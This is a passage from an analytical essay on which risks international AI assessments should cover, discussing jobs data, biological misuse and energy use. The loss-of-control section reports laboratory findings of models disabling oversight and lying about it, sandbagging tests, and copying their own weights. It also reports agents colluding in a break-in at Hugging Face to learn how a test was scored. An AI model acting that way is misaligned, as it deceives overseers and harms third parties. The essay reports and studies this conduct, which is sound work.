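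### When smaller harms add up to a catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that present harms can lead to catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until one more shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

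Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust official information riot, and governments fail to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into wars.

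To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a cyberattack on this scale happens once in 20 years, and that a healthy society fails to recover from 1 in 1,000 such attacks. The yearly risk of collapse is then 1 in 20,000. If distrust and unemployment raise the chance of failure to 1 in 50, the yearly risk rises twentyfold to 1 in 1,000, even though attacks are no more frequent and neither distrust nor unemployment would destroy a society on its own.

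If Kasirzadeh is right, severity does not justify leaving out all present harms. A team that cares only about catastrophe would still have to study surveillance, manipulation and job losses. It would also have to study how they interact, which is difficult in a report that gives each risk a separate chapter. But this would not justify restoring every subject dropped in 2026, because Kasirzadeh accepts that some social risks have no bearing on human survival. Privacy violations and discrimination contribute to the collapse in the scenario, while copyright and the environment play no part.

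The main objection is that the idea is too vague to test. Almost any harm weakens something, so campaigners against almost any harm could claim that it contributes to a future collapse. Kasirzadeh replies that the world is this complex, and proposes monitoring and computer simulations to find the points at which damage becomes hard to reverse. The paper leaves setting those thresholds to later research. Until someone sets them, assessors cannot tell how close a society is to collapse or how much a biased lending program contributes to it. The hypothesis is a good reason for a chapter on how risks interact, but it does not yet help to rank the other chapters.

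Relying too heavily on the argument that present harms might lead to catastrophe could also weaken the case for covering them. A woman who loses a job because of faulty software has been wronged whether or not civilisation is at risk. If assessments covered discrimination only because it might contribute to collapse, an assessor who doubted that collapse would happen could leave it out.

### Limited pages and limited time

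The first premise is much stronger for a single assessment than for society as a whole, because a report has a publication date, a chair and a length that busy officials will tolerate. A biosecurity specialist loses no time when a lawyer writes about copyright, but the chair, the lead writers and the reviewers who read the full draft have more work.

The second premise was weak for the 2025 Safety Report, which gave the environment more pages than loss of control. It is stronger for the 2026 edition, mainly because that edition dropped the other chapters.

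The page counts do not support the third premise in its simple form. If catastrophic risk had taken the space that bias and the environment lost, the remaining risk chapters should have grown, but together they shrank. The 2026 edition does support a weaker version of the argument. Once the team wanted a shorter report, its focus on the frontier determined which subjects it cut, and much of the cut material covered present harms such as bias and privacy violations.

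The team could have shortened the six dropped chapters instead of removing them. If it had cut them as much as the chapter on jobs, they would have taken up about 21 pages, down from 38.

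## How much evidence a risk needs before an assessment includes it

A team that shortens its chapters still has to decide which risks deserve a chapter. People who distrust talk of catastrophe say experts should report harms that have already happened, while defenders of research on catastrophic risk want experts to include harms that would be terrible if they happened. Hardly anyone on either side follows their own rule consistently, though both rules sound reasonable.

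### The evidence dilemma

Evidence about AI tends to arrive late, so governments risk acting too early or waiting too long, a problem called the evidence dilemma. In 2025 Bengio warned that a risk may emerge so suddenly that governments that waited can no longer do anything about it. One sudden change was cheating with AI in schools and universities, which went from negligible to widespread within a year.

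Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2026 that acting early can do harm as well as waste effort. They said evidence is slow to arrive because researchers often cannot tell why a model gives a particular answer, and tests before release often fail to predict how a system behaves afterwards. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that by the time governments have the evidence they need for a decision, it may be too late to make it. The panel called this dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and suggested ways to get evidence sooner, such as testing systems in realistic environments and tracking them after release.

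These statements are all about when governments should act. An assessment commits nobody to act, so it can accept weaker evidence than a law needs. Readers lose a little time if experts spend four pages on a danger that never materialises, but officials may have to learn the basics during an emergency if the report leaves out one that does. A low threshold can't by itself decide what to include, because a report with limited pages has room for only some of the risks that pass it.

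### Two rules that neither side applies consistently

The rule of including documented harms is vague, because a harm can be documented without anyone knowing how common it is. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, listed scams, sexual deepfakes, biased answers, unreliable answers and privacy violations as well-established harms. People had recorded cases of each, but the report also noted that reliable statistics on harm from fake content were lacking, and that there was little evidence on how widespread harm from unreliable answers was. An assessment that included only harms of known frequency would have to leave out much of the list.

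Campaigners demand evidence mainly for catastrophic risks. The signatories of the open letter to Rishi Sunak dismissed the Bletchley summit's agenda as speculation, and Amnesty International used similar language. But Davies and Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute included mass unemployment among AI safety concerns, although nobody has yet seen AI cause it.

Defenders of covering loss of control argue that waiting for proof defeats the purpose, because a fully documented case would be the disaster itself. That is true, but it is equally true of any disaster someone could imagine. So even people who think a risk's severity can justify including it before it is proven need a test of whether it is plausible.

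The 2026 Safety Report does not follow the severity rule either. Its chapter on human autonomy cites, among other findings, a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of using it. Bengio and colleagues also discuss whether many small losses of skill could add up to society-wide harm, an idea they call "highly speculative".

### An Indian list that leaves out catastrophe and mass unemployment

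In *ASTRA*, Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues (2026) set the threshold for including a risk more openly. The team, based mainly at Ashoka University in India, collected examples of AI going wrong in Indian education and lending and sorted them into 37 kinds of risk for auditors, regulators and developers. Some of these risks would be easy to miss outside India, such as credit models that reproduce caste exclusion or digital lessons that stop when the power fails.

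The authors exclude catastrophic risks that "remain speculative in India's current deployment landscape". They name six:

- an AI system that improves itself and escapes human oversight
- an AI system that pursues a badly specified goal and takes over resources people need to survive
- so much fake media that people no longer share any basic facts
- a decline in human thinking over decades
- job losses across the whole economy
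- foreign control of data and computing power, unless it causes an observable incident in a particular Indian system

They explain that economic models project job losses but that nobody can yet verify these losses in present deployments. So a rule that excludes superintelligence also excludes jobs and the power of large technology companies, two of the subjects that critics of the Bletchley agenda most wanted covered.

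Aggarwal and colleagues also test whether a new version of the AI system could reduce the harm. Mass unemployment fails this test too, since a better model would not prevent it and might speed it up. Loss of control seems to pass, because a system that escapes oversight has a design fault that a better version might fix, so only the evidence requirement keeps it off the list.

Even this team doesn't apply its rule strictly. The list has entries for threatened IT jobs and concentrated computing power, and another describes a model that gives non-experts step-by-step instructions for harmful biological compounds, without naming an actual case. The team also writes that the probability of AI failures is often impossible to estimate, but their potential severity "can, and must, be rigorously assessed". This is close to the rule that defenders of catastrophic-risk research use.

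The exclusions make sense for an auditor checking a school app. They would work less well for an international assessment, partly because India has too few records of harm from AI, as the paper itself points out. A rule that admits only documented harm favours countries that keep good records. If lending software wrongly rejects a farmer in a remote district, the case may never reach an incident database. Campaigners who want assessments to pay more attention to poorer countries therefore have a reason to be wary of a strict standard of proof.

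### How the evidence on loss of control changed

In 2025 Bengio described loss of control as a set of "hypothetical future scenarios". Experts broadly agreed that AI at the time lacked the abilities needed to cause it, but disagreed about the next several years. The new evidence was limited to modest progress in relevant skills, such as using computers without help, gaining unauthorised access to systems and finding ways to evade oversight.

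A year later Bengio and colleagues still judged that current systems lacked the abilities, but they had more evidence to report. They divided the risk into three conditions. AI systems would need abilities that could undermine human control, a tendency to use them in that way, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity. Several laboratory results were relevant to the abilities and the tendency:

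- Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done.
- Some models scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.
- In at least one study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) to new servers.

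These results were limited because researchers had set up the situations to see whether the behaviour would occur, and the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. They could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers, and they lost track of long tasks. But models were already getting better at long tasks. Bengio and colleagues reported that the length of task an agent could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In July 2026 the UN panel cited a study that found a doubling every four to seven months for certain software tasks, or roughly a three- to eightfold increase each year.

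Models increasingly recognise when researchers are testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Assessors who wait for tests to reveal a danger may wait too long, because the most capable models may also be the hardest to test.

The UN panel used stronger language, writing that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as systems gain more freedom to act, and that evidence was accumulating of agents already violating instructions. It listed biological misuse, jobs and the environment among the areas where it cannot draw confident conclusions, but not loss of control. Five months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had found too little evidence to determine whether today's behaviour would develop into loss of control. The panel's list gives only examples, but omitting loss of control makes the panel look surer than the evidence allows.

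### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, during a test of their cybersecurity skills, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that many had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

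The break-in is strong evidence that such behaviour also occurs outside staged experiments. The target was a real company, and the agents cooperated in a way their developer had not approved. When Bengio and colleagues wrote the 2026 Safety Report, some researchers already worried that agents might collude, but there was little evidence that they did.

The episode does not show that a catastrophe is close. Loss of control would be hard or impossible to reverse, whereas here outside investigators were studying the agents' reasoning within weeks. The agents' apparent motive was also narrow. They resembled a student who breaks into an office to find out how an exam is marked, which does not suggest a wish to escape or gain power. OpenAI was testing hacking skills, so the episode is weaker evidence of how agents would behave in an accounts department. A single incident is also not enough to estimate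 how often such things happen.

According to Bengio and colleagues, some experts who consider catastrophic loss of control implausible think that AI will never have the necessary abilities, while others think that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The break-in weakens the monitoring argument, because the agents' isolation failed and the attack succeeded before anyone stopped it. It is still fair to call a permanent loss of control or mass death speculative, but no longer the claim that AI agents might work together to do damage that nobody asked for.

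### Biological misuse and a trial with 153 novices

The evidence on biological weapons has moved less steadily. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

Tests of knowledge had suggested the opposite. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. Both results can be right, because a person can get excellent advice and still carry out an experiment badly.

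A statistically insignificant result also does not prove there was no effect. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose researchers divide 150 people into two equal groups and 5% of those without AI succeed. The trial would detect an increase to 20% with AI about four times in five, but it would miss an increase to 10% about as often. That doubling could matter a great deal if many people tried. The models in the real trial are also more than a year old.

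Developers have used a standard that differs from both rules. In 2025, several of them added safeguards because they could not rule out a risk. That standard is sensible for a precaution like a chatbot filter, but an assessment that used it to choose chapters would include almost every risk, since researchers can rarely rule one out.

The UN panel still listed the subject as an evidence gap in July 2026, five months after the trial. At least for laboratory work by novices, the panel's caution about the extent of the risk fits the trial's results better than its statement that AI is lowering the expertise needed.

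Assessments should still cover biological misuse, because a security minister needs to know that the best available trial found no large effect. If assessors included only documented attacks, they would leave out this reassuring evidence as well as any warnings.

### How to cover a poorly documented risk without overstating it

Assessors can give a risk a sentence, a section, a chapter or a place in the executive summary, and require more evidence at each step. The summary needs the most care because many officials will read nothing else. In its summary, the UN panel warns that weak risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" and gives examples that range from fraud to biotechnology. Readers can't tell from that passage that fraud with AI is well documented but rarely catastrophic, while a biological attack could be catastrophic but is poorly understood.

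Confidence labels would help. The authors of the IPCC's climate reports rate their confidence on a five-step scale from very low to very high, and they consider both the strength of the evidence and how far experts agree. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence in prose and list the gaps for each risk, which is careful but makes risks hard to compare. Labels work best when they apply to single claims, because one risk can rest on both strong and weak evidence. For the two risks discussed here, they might look like this:

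| Claim | Evidence by late 2026 | Possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Some AI agents break rules to reach a goal | laboratory tests and the Hugging Face break-in | high |
| Agents can keep running when people try to stop them | partial success in laboratory tests | low |
| Loss of control would lead to mass death | theory and divided expert opinion | very low |
| Chatbots can answer expert questions relevant to biological weapons | tests against specialists | high |
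| Chatbots help novices with the laboratory work | conflicting studies, and a trial of older models without a significant effect | low |

Very low confidence means that experts cannot tell whether a claim is true, not that the claim is probably false. An assessment has to explain this to readers who are new to confidence scales.

Scenarios are useful when they state what would have to happen. A scenario for loss of control could specify which of the three conditions hold and what would prevent the outcome, so readers could check each step against new evidence. The UN panel's long-term path for AI includes self-improving agents and "exponential acceleration of the technology", but the panel gave neither the conditions for these developments nor their probability.

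Forecasts put numbers on risks, but nobody can check the probability of an event that has never happened until it is too late. Forecasts of earlier steps, such as when agents will be able to rent computers without human help, are more useful because people can check them sooner. Experts have often underestimated what AI will be able to do. In 2025 Bengio admitted that he and many others had thought a test of abstract reasoning was out of reach until o3 achieved a breakthrough on it, and the UN panel notes that AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad significantly earlier than many experts had predicted. These errors are a reason to doubt confident claims that a dangerous ability will stay out of reach, but they do not help anyone estimate whether an AI system would use that ability to cause harm.

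Assessments can also say who disagrees and why. The phrase "some experts believe" does not show whether three people hold a view or three hundred. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute over loss of control to different expectations about AI's abilities, its behaviour and how people will deploy it. They could add what evidence would change each side's mind. The UN panel states that its members need not endorse every point, but it does not identify the points on which they differ. If members who doubt the passages on loss of control signed a short statement of their reasons, governments could weigh those reasons.

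## Jobs, wages and inequality as a subject of assessment

Nobody has yet seen AI cause mass unemployment, so an assessment limited to documented harms would leave the subject out. UK officials did not make mass automation a focus of the Bletchley summit, but the International AI Safety Report kept its chapter on jobs in 2026, when it dropped bias and the environment. Jobs are also an instructive case because economists, unions and international organisations were already studying them, and because the same software can eliminate one person's job and make another person more productive.

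### Why the chapter on jobs survived

The foreword and statement of scope in the 2026 Safety Report do not explain this choice, but a possible reason can be inferred from the chapter. Bengio and colleagues write that the effects on workers depend on how broadly capable AI becomes, how fast it improves and how quickly firms adopt it. If agents could reliably manage long sequences of tasks within a few years, disruption would probably speed up. The chapter therefore follows from the report's forecasts of AI capabilities more directly than a chapter on bias would.

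The team also had economists to draw on. Daron Acemoglu of MIT advised on both full editions, and Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI helped write both. But Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for his work on algorithmic bias, also advised on both, and the chapter on bias was still dropped.

Politics may have helped, because both the Paris signatories and the American administration wanted studies of AI's effects on work. No published record shows that this influenced the team.

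The surviving chapter covers less of working life than it did in 2025. That year Bengio described software that assigns tasks, monitors staff and influences dismissals in warehouses and call centres, often harming workers' wellbeing. He also cited the right to work in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The 2026 chapter omits both and concentrates on employment, wages and adoption, which economists usually study. The unions that protested before the Bletchley summit had complained about employers using algorithms to fire people. Most of the management software Bengio described was task-specific, so the report's restriction to general-purpose AI may explain its omission.

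### What the three reports conclude

In January 2025 Bengio expected general-purpose AI to transform many jobs, create some and eliminate others, with effects that differed between countries and between workers in the same job. He had little evidence on how AI had affected employment. Among firms that reported using AI, 27% said it had replaced some workers' tasks, but only 5% reported any change in employment, and more than half of those changes were increases.

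Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that national studies in the United States and Denmark had found no effect on total employment, but that other studies had found fewer jobs for early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those with many tasks that AI could do or help with. In the UK, firms with high exposure had slowed their hiring, particularly for junior posts. Demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply after the release of ChatGPT, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%.

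In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI declined to draw a clear conclusion about the labour market. Its members thought that tasks, new kinds of work and job quality were more useful subjects than simple job displacement. They also noted that about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The executive summary changes 1940 to 1945 and leaves out the country, so a finding about one rich country reads like a finding about the world.

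The Safety Report excludes benefits from its scope, but it could not leave them out on this subject. It reports that AI usually makes people 15% to 30% more productive in real workplaces, because the effect on jobs can't be worked out without that figure. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AI halves the time it takes to translate a page. If lower prices double the number of pages customers order, a translation agency needs as many translators as before. If orders rise by only 20%, the same productivity gain means the agency needs 40% fewer.

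### Payrolls in the United States

The UN panel compares an American study with a Danish one. It reports that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, citing the 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. The paper's November revision puts the decline at 16% after allowing for shocks that affected whole firms.

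Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) have since extended the paper to June 2026 and adopted a simpler measure, which they calculate in three steps:

1. They take monthly records from ADP, a payroll company, for firms that appear in every month since January 2021. These firms have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in the sample.
2. They match each job title to an occupation and sort the occupations into five groups by exposure, using ratings by the GPT-4 model of which tasks a language model could affect.
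3. They compare how employment in the groups has changed since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

The number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

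Firms mostly did this by hiring fewer young people and did not lay off more of them. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and the economists found no sign of widespread job losses. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large change in their employment barely alters the total.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress they have not shown that AI is the cause. Occupations more and less exposed to AI had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. When they compare only the most and least exposed groups and adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap shrinks from about 18 percentage points to 9. Something else may be hurting young graduates, or the adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, since AI is good at the formal knowledge that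 universities teach.

One result does point towards AI as a cause. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, but did not fall consistently in those where people mostly use it as an aid. A general slump in hiring would not obviously produce that difference. The economists also argued in a February note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), that higher interest rates were a poor explanation for the fall in entry-level hiring.

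### Surveys and records in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study is based on people's actual use of AI. The 2025 version, which the UN panel cites, found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation, and ruled out effects larger than 1%. Users saved an average of 3% of their time. The March 2026 version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, ruled out average effects above 2%.

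Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 exposed occupations, such as accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. In late 2024 they received answers from 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings, hours and occupation. The economists then compared how these outcomes changed for chatbot users and for similar non-users after chatbots arrived. If both groups' earnings had grown by 4%, for example, the estimated effect would be zero.

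Even daily chatbot users showed no effect on earnings on average, but work did change in other ways. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained people to use them, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Most users spent the saved time on other tasks. A few moved into better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but they were too few to raise the average.

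### How both studies can be right

The UN panel treats the contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That is possible, but these two studies are poor evidence for it. Humlum and Vestergaard describe Danish hiring and firing costs as low and similar to American ones. More importantly, they found the same fall in early-career employment in exposed Danish occupations. The revision reporting this came out four months before the panel's report, which cites the older version.

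The studies differ mainly in what they compare. The American research compares occupations more exposed to AI with less exposed ones, whereas the Danish research compares people and firms that use chatbots with those that do not. Surveys of workers leave out graduates who are not hired, so those graduates' lost income does not affect the average earnings of chatbot users.

Humlum and Vestergaard addressed part of this problem by examining hiring at each workplace. Firms that encouraged chatbot use did not reduce their hiring of young workers more than other firms did. Either something other than AI caused the decline, or AI also affects firms that have not adopted it. A law firm might take on fewer trainees because its partners expect AI to do the work soon, or because it is losing clients to a rival that uses AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that comparing adopters with other firms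 would miss both effects.

The Danish records end in December 2024, and AI agents have become far more capable since then. The panel's phrase "near-zero macroeconomic effects" also overstates the findings, because the study covers 11 occupations and a comparison between users and non-users cannot measure a change that affects both.

A fair summary for a minister is that young people have found it harder to enter occupations exposed to AI and that AI is a plausible cause, but that nobody has yet measured how much of the difficulty it explains.

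### Results from the summer and autumn of 2026

Newer studies mostly show the same pattern. In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 article for the Banque de France, that hiring of young people on permanent contracts had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. Fewer contracts were also ending, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment at other firms.

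Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, tested whether unemployment rose among recent American graduates in summer 2026. They chose June to August because graduate unemployment is usually high then, and 2026 might be the first year when enough workplaces used AI to affect it. They found no spike compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not looking for one made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either. A Yale Budget Lab analysis of 14 October also found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

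These findings are compatible with the payroll data, because a graduate who cannot find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop and count as employed, though probably on a lower wage than she expected. In ADP's records, growth in the less exposed occupations offset most of the decline, so employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2% overall. Reporting only unemployment would miss the worse match between graduates and jobs, while reporting only the 19% would suggest that far more people were out of work than are.

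### Why growth forecasts differ so much

Forecasts of the whole economy vary far more than these measurements. Humlum and Vestergaard quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. They also quote Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. The UN panel collects several forecasts, which differ in units as well as in size:

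| Forecast | Quantity | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% over ten years | total factor productivity, meaning output from the same labour and capital | AI cheaply performs only a small share of all work |
| 5–7% over ten years | gross domestic product | AI affects much more work, and firms adopt it widely |
| Roughly tenfold | output under full automation | machines can replace people in nearly all tasks |

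Simple arithmetic explains much of the gap between the lower two forecasts. The productivity gain is roughly the share of the economy's work that AI affects multiplied by the saving on that work. If AI affects 5% of work and cuts its cost by 15%, productivity rises by 0.75%. If it affects 25% of work and cuts its cost by 25%, the gain is just over 6%. These numbers are illustrative, not the forecasters' own, but they show how two people can accept the same chatbot trials and still expect very different growth because they disagree about how many tasks the trials represent.

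The tenfold figure comes from a different kind of model. While people remain essential to some tasks, those tasks limit growth, however cheap everything else becomes. If machines can do nearly everything, firms can expand output by building more machines. In the scenario the panel cites, workers' share of income falls from around 60% towards zero once automation passes about 80% of tasks, and real wages drop sharply. Hardship increases along with output, so the growth figure alone would make the scenario look beneficial.

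The panel also reports a survey of economists and other experts, whose median forecast for the United States in 2030 is 1.2% a year. In the main text, the panel describes this as AI's contribution to total factor productivity, but in a footnote it describes it as total factor productivity growth, which would include gains from every other source. If the footnote is right, AI's contribution is much smaller than the text suggests. The same experts expect 1.9% to 2.0% if AI advances rapidly. The difference of 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points a year is a better estimate of what they think AI could add.

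Most of the disagreement in that survey was among people considering the same scenario for AI progress. The panel concludes that the debate is about how labour markets absorb AI. Bengio and colleagues instead trace many of the disputes among economists to different views on whether AI will eventually do nearly all valuable work more cheaply than people. Both could be right, because the survey covers only the period to 2030, while the question Bengio and colleagues raise has no time limit. A panel of AI researchers could therefore agree on every technical question and still not know what will happen to jobs over the next few years.

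### Who gains within a country

Researchers once expected AI to widen pay gaps because well-paid office workers use it most. Bengio cites a simulation in which inequality between high-paid and low-paid occupations in advanced economies rises by 10% within a decade. But in studies of workers within a single occupation, such as one in which AI assistance made customer service agents 14% more productive on average, beginners tend to improve more than experts.

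The payroll data complicate that hopeful result. If AI lets a beginner do nearly as much as an expert, the pay gap between them may shrink, but an employer may also decide that it needs fewer beginners. Inequality could fall among people with jobs while it grows between them and those who cannot get one. An assessor who looked only at wages would report only the fall in inequality.

AI's effect on workers also depends on which tasks it takes over. Bengio and colleagues cite research showing that when machines do the expert parts of a job, more people can do it, so employment rises and wages fall. When machines do the simple parts, the job requires more skill, so wages rise and fewer people hold it. Neither outcome is clearly good or bad for workers as a group.

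Gains can also go to owners instead of workers. Labour's share of world income fell by about six percentage points between 1980 and 2022, according to Bengio, and a tenth of earners typically receive most of the income from capital. The UN panel adds that governments that rely on taxing wages would lose revenue just as more people needed support.

### The countries where most workers live

Most of this evidence describes a minority of the world's workers. The UN panel warns that policy based on it may not suit the places where two thirds of workers live. The American payroll study, for example, covers only full-time employees, includes few firms with fewer than ten people, and underrepresents workers in shops, hotels and restaurants. Payroll studies also leave out workers who have no payroll record, such as street traders in Lagos and farm labourers in Bihar.

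Measures of exposure have a similar weakness. Both the American and the Danish economists rely on O*NET, a US database of the tasks in each occupation. Anyone who applies it to Kenya assumes that a Kenyan clerk does the same work as an American one, with the same computer and internet connection.

The International Monetary Fund estimates that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones are exposed to AI. Lower exposure protects workers from replacement, but fewer of them can benefit. The UN panel reports that research by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank in Latin America found exposure concentrated among urban, educated workers in formal jobs. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that AI's effect on growth could be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in low-income ones.

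Poorer countries could also lose work they now do for richer ones. If an American company replaces a call centre in Manila with a chatbot, American statistics show higher productivity and no lost jobs, while the losses appear only in the Philippines. Studies of a single country cannot connect the two. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) begins to widen the evidence by covering 41 countries. It separates the effect of higher productivity across a firm from changes in demand for particular kinds of worker.

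AI also creates some work in these countries, such as labelling data and rating chatbots' answers. The workers are often on short contracts with few protections, and some have to look at violent or disturbing material. Bengio described this "ghost work" in 2025 in the chapter on the global research divide, but his team dropped the chapter a year later.

### Safety, economics or progress

Governments, unions and economists disagree about what kind of problem AI's effects on jobs, wages and inequality are. Treating them as a safety matter makes sense if the test is harm to people's lives. Bengio cites studies finding that losing a job raised a person's risk of death by 50–100% in the following year and lowered their earnings for up to 20 years. These studies concern job loss in general, and nobody has shown that AI has caused deaths this way. But they make it hard to argue that economic harm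 is too mild to count as a safety issue.

Unions want a say in how employers introduce AI, and they care about this as much as about the number of jobs. Economists tend to focus on how the labour market adjusts. Past automation caused hardship for displaced workers and later raised wages for many people, but economists disagree about whether a technology that could do nearly all tasks would have the same effects.

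Governments have shifted in how they treat AI's effects on jobs. UK officials left mass automation to other forums, and in 2025 the US administration said it expected AI to help workers. That may prove right for most people, but an assessment should not assume it, because higher productivity benefits workers only if demand grows or employers share the gains.

The practical answer depends partly on what each body can measure:

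- The ILO brings together governments, employers and unions. It can draw on household surveys, which reach informal workers and show something of job quality.
- The IMF can compare exposure, growth and tax revenue across nearly all countries, but it cannot tell why one firm stopped hiring.
- The OECD has comparable statistics for mostly rich members. It also wrote the scenarios for AI progress that Bengio's team uses, so it can connect the technology to jobs better than most.
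- National statistical offices hold the records of pay and hours. Few of them can link those records to AI use as Statistics Denmark did.
- AI developers know which tasks people give to their models, but not whether those people keep their jobs.

A scientific assessment can add to these sources by combining them and connecting them to forecasts of what AI will be able to do. This is a reason for a report about frontier AI to include a short chapter on jobs and for the UN panel to cover them at greater length, using data from the ILO, the IMF and the OECD. The UN panel, which has no mandate for new research, has asked countries to update their statistics and wants AI developers to give statisticians more access.

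## Energy, water and environmental damage as a subject of assessment

Researchers struggle to separate AI's environmental damage from that of other computing, because a data centre that runs chatbots may also store email and stream films. The 2025 edition of the Safety Report had a chapter covering this damage, but the 2026 edition dropped it.

In July 2026, members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI listed energy and water use, greenhouse gas emissions, electronic waste and pressure on critical minerals as environmental harms of AI, and wrote that the Global South suffers disproportionately. The passage gives no figures, so a minister can't tell from it how much damage to expect.

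The panel also planned a brief on AI and the environment. But its first thematic brief, announced on 21 September in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), was about the Hugging Face break-in, and no environment brief seems to have followed by early December. The panel intends its briefs for "pressing issues as they arise", which probably favours sudden incidents over damage that builds up slowly.

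### Why estimates of the footprint differ

Researchers can agree on every measurement and still publish very different footprints, because they count different things.

Developers use electricity to train a model and again each time someone uses it. Suppose training takes 50 gigawatt-hours (GWh) and each query takes 0.3 watt-hours (Wh). If people send 10 billion queries a day, queries will have used more electricity than training after about 17 days. If only a few thousand scientists use the model, training will always account for most of the electricity. Estimates of the electricity used in training may leave out the failed experiments that came before the final run.

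Electricity use is a poor guide to carbon emissions. Generating a kilowatt-hour from coal emits about 1 kg of carbon dioxide, from gas about 0.4 kg, and from wind almost nothing. Companies can also buy certificates from a distant wind farm and report low emissions for a data centre on a mostly coal-powered grid. Two emissions figures for the same data centre can therefore differ by a factor of several, even if both follow accepted rules.

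Data centres evaporate water to cool their servers, and many power stations evaporate water to generate electricity, so estimates of a data centre's water use depend on whether they include both. If a data centre uses 100 GWh a year and evaporates 1 litre per kWh on site, while its power stations evaporate another 1.5 litres per kWh, its annual water use is 100 million litres counting only the site and 250 million counting both. An operator can save water on site by switching to air cooling, but this usually takes more electricity, so power stations may use more water. Using the same amount of water also does more harm in a dry region than in a wet one.

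Electricity figures leave out the damage from producing and disposing of hardware. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) covers the hardware's life cycle from mining through chip manufacturing and construction to disposal. A company that replaces its chips every three years instead of every six roughly doubles the yearly damage from making and discarding them, even if its electricity use stays the same. The UN panel lists the lack of standard measurement across this life cycle as an evidence gap.

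### How much of data centres' electricity goes to AI

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises governments on energy, estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that this was 17% more than the year before, while global electricity demand grew by 3%. Data centres used about 1.7% of the world's electricity, based on the total of 28,600 TWh in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. The agency expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of the total.

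For data centres that focus on AI, the IEA's summary gives growth rates but no total. Their consumption rose by 50% in 2025, and the agency expects it to triple by 2030. These figures are enough to calculate a ceiling:

1. All data centres together used about 70 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024.
2. A 50% rise means that a third of AI-focused centres' consumption in 2025 was new.
3. If other data centres did not use less than before, that third was at most 70 TWh, so AI-focused centres used at most about 210 TWh, or 43% of the total.

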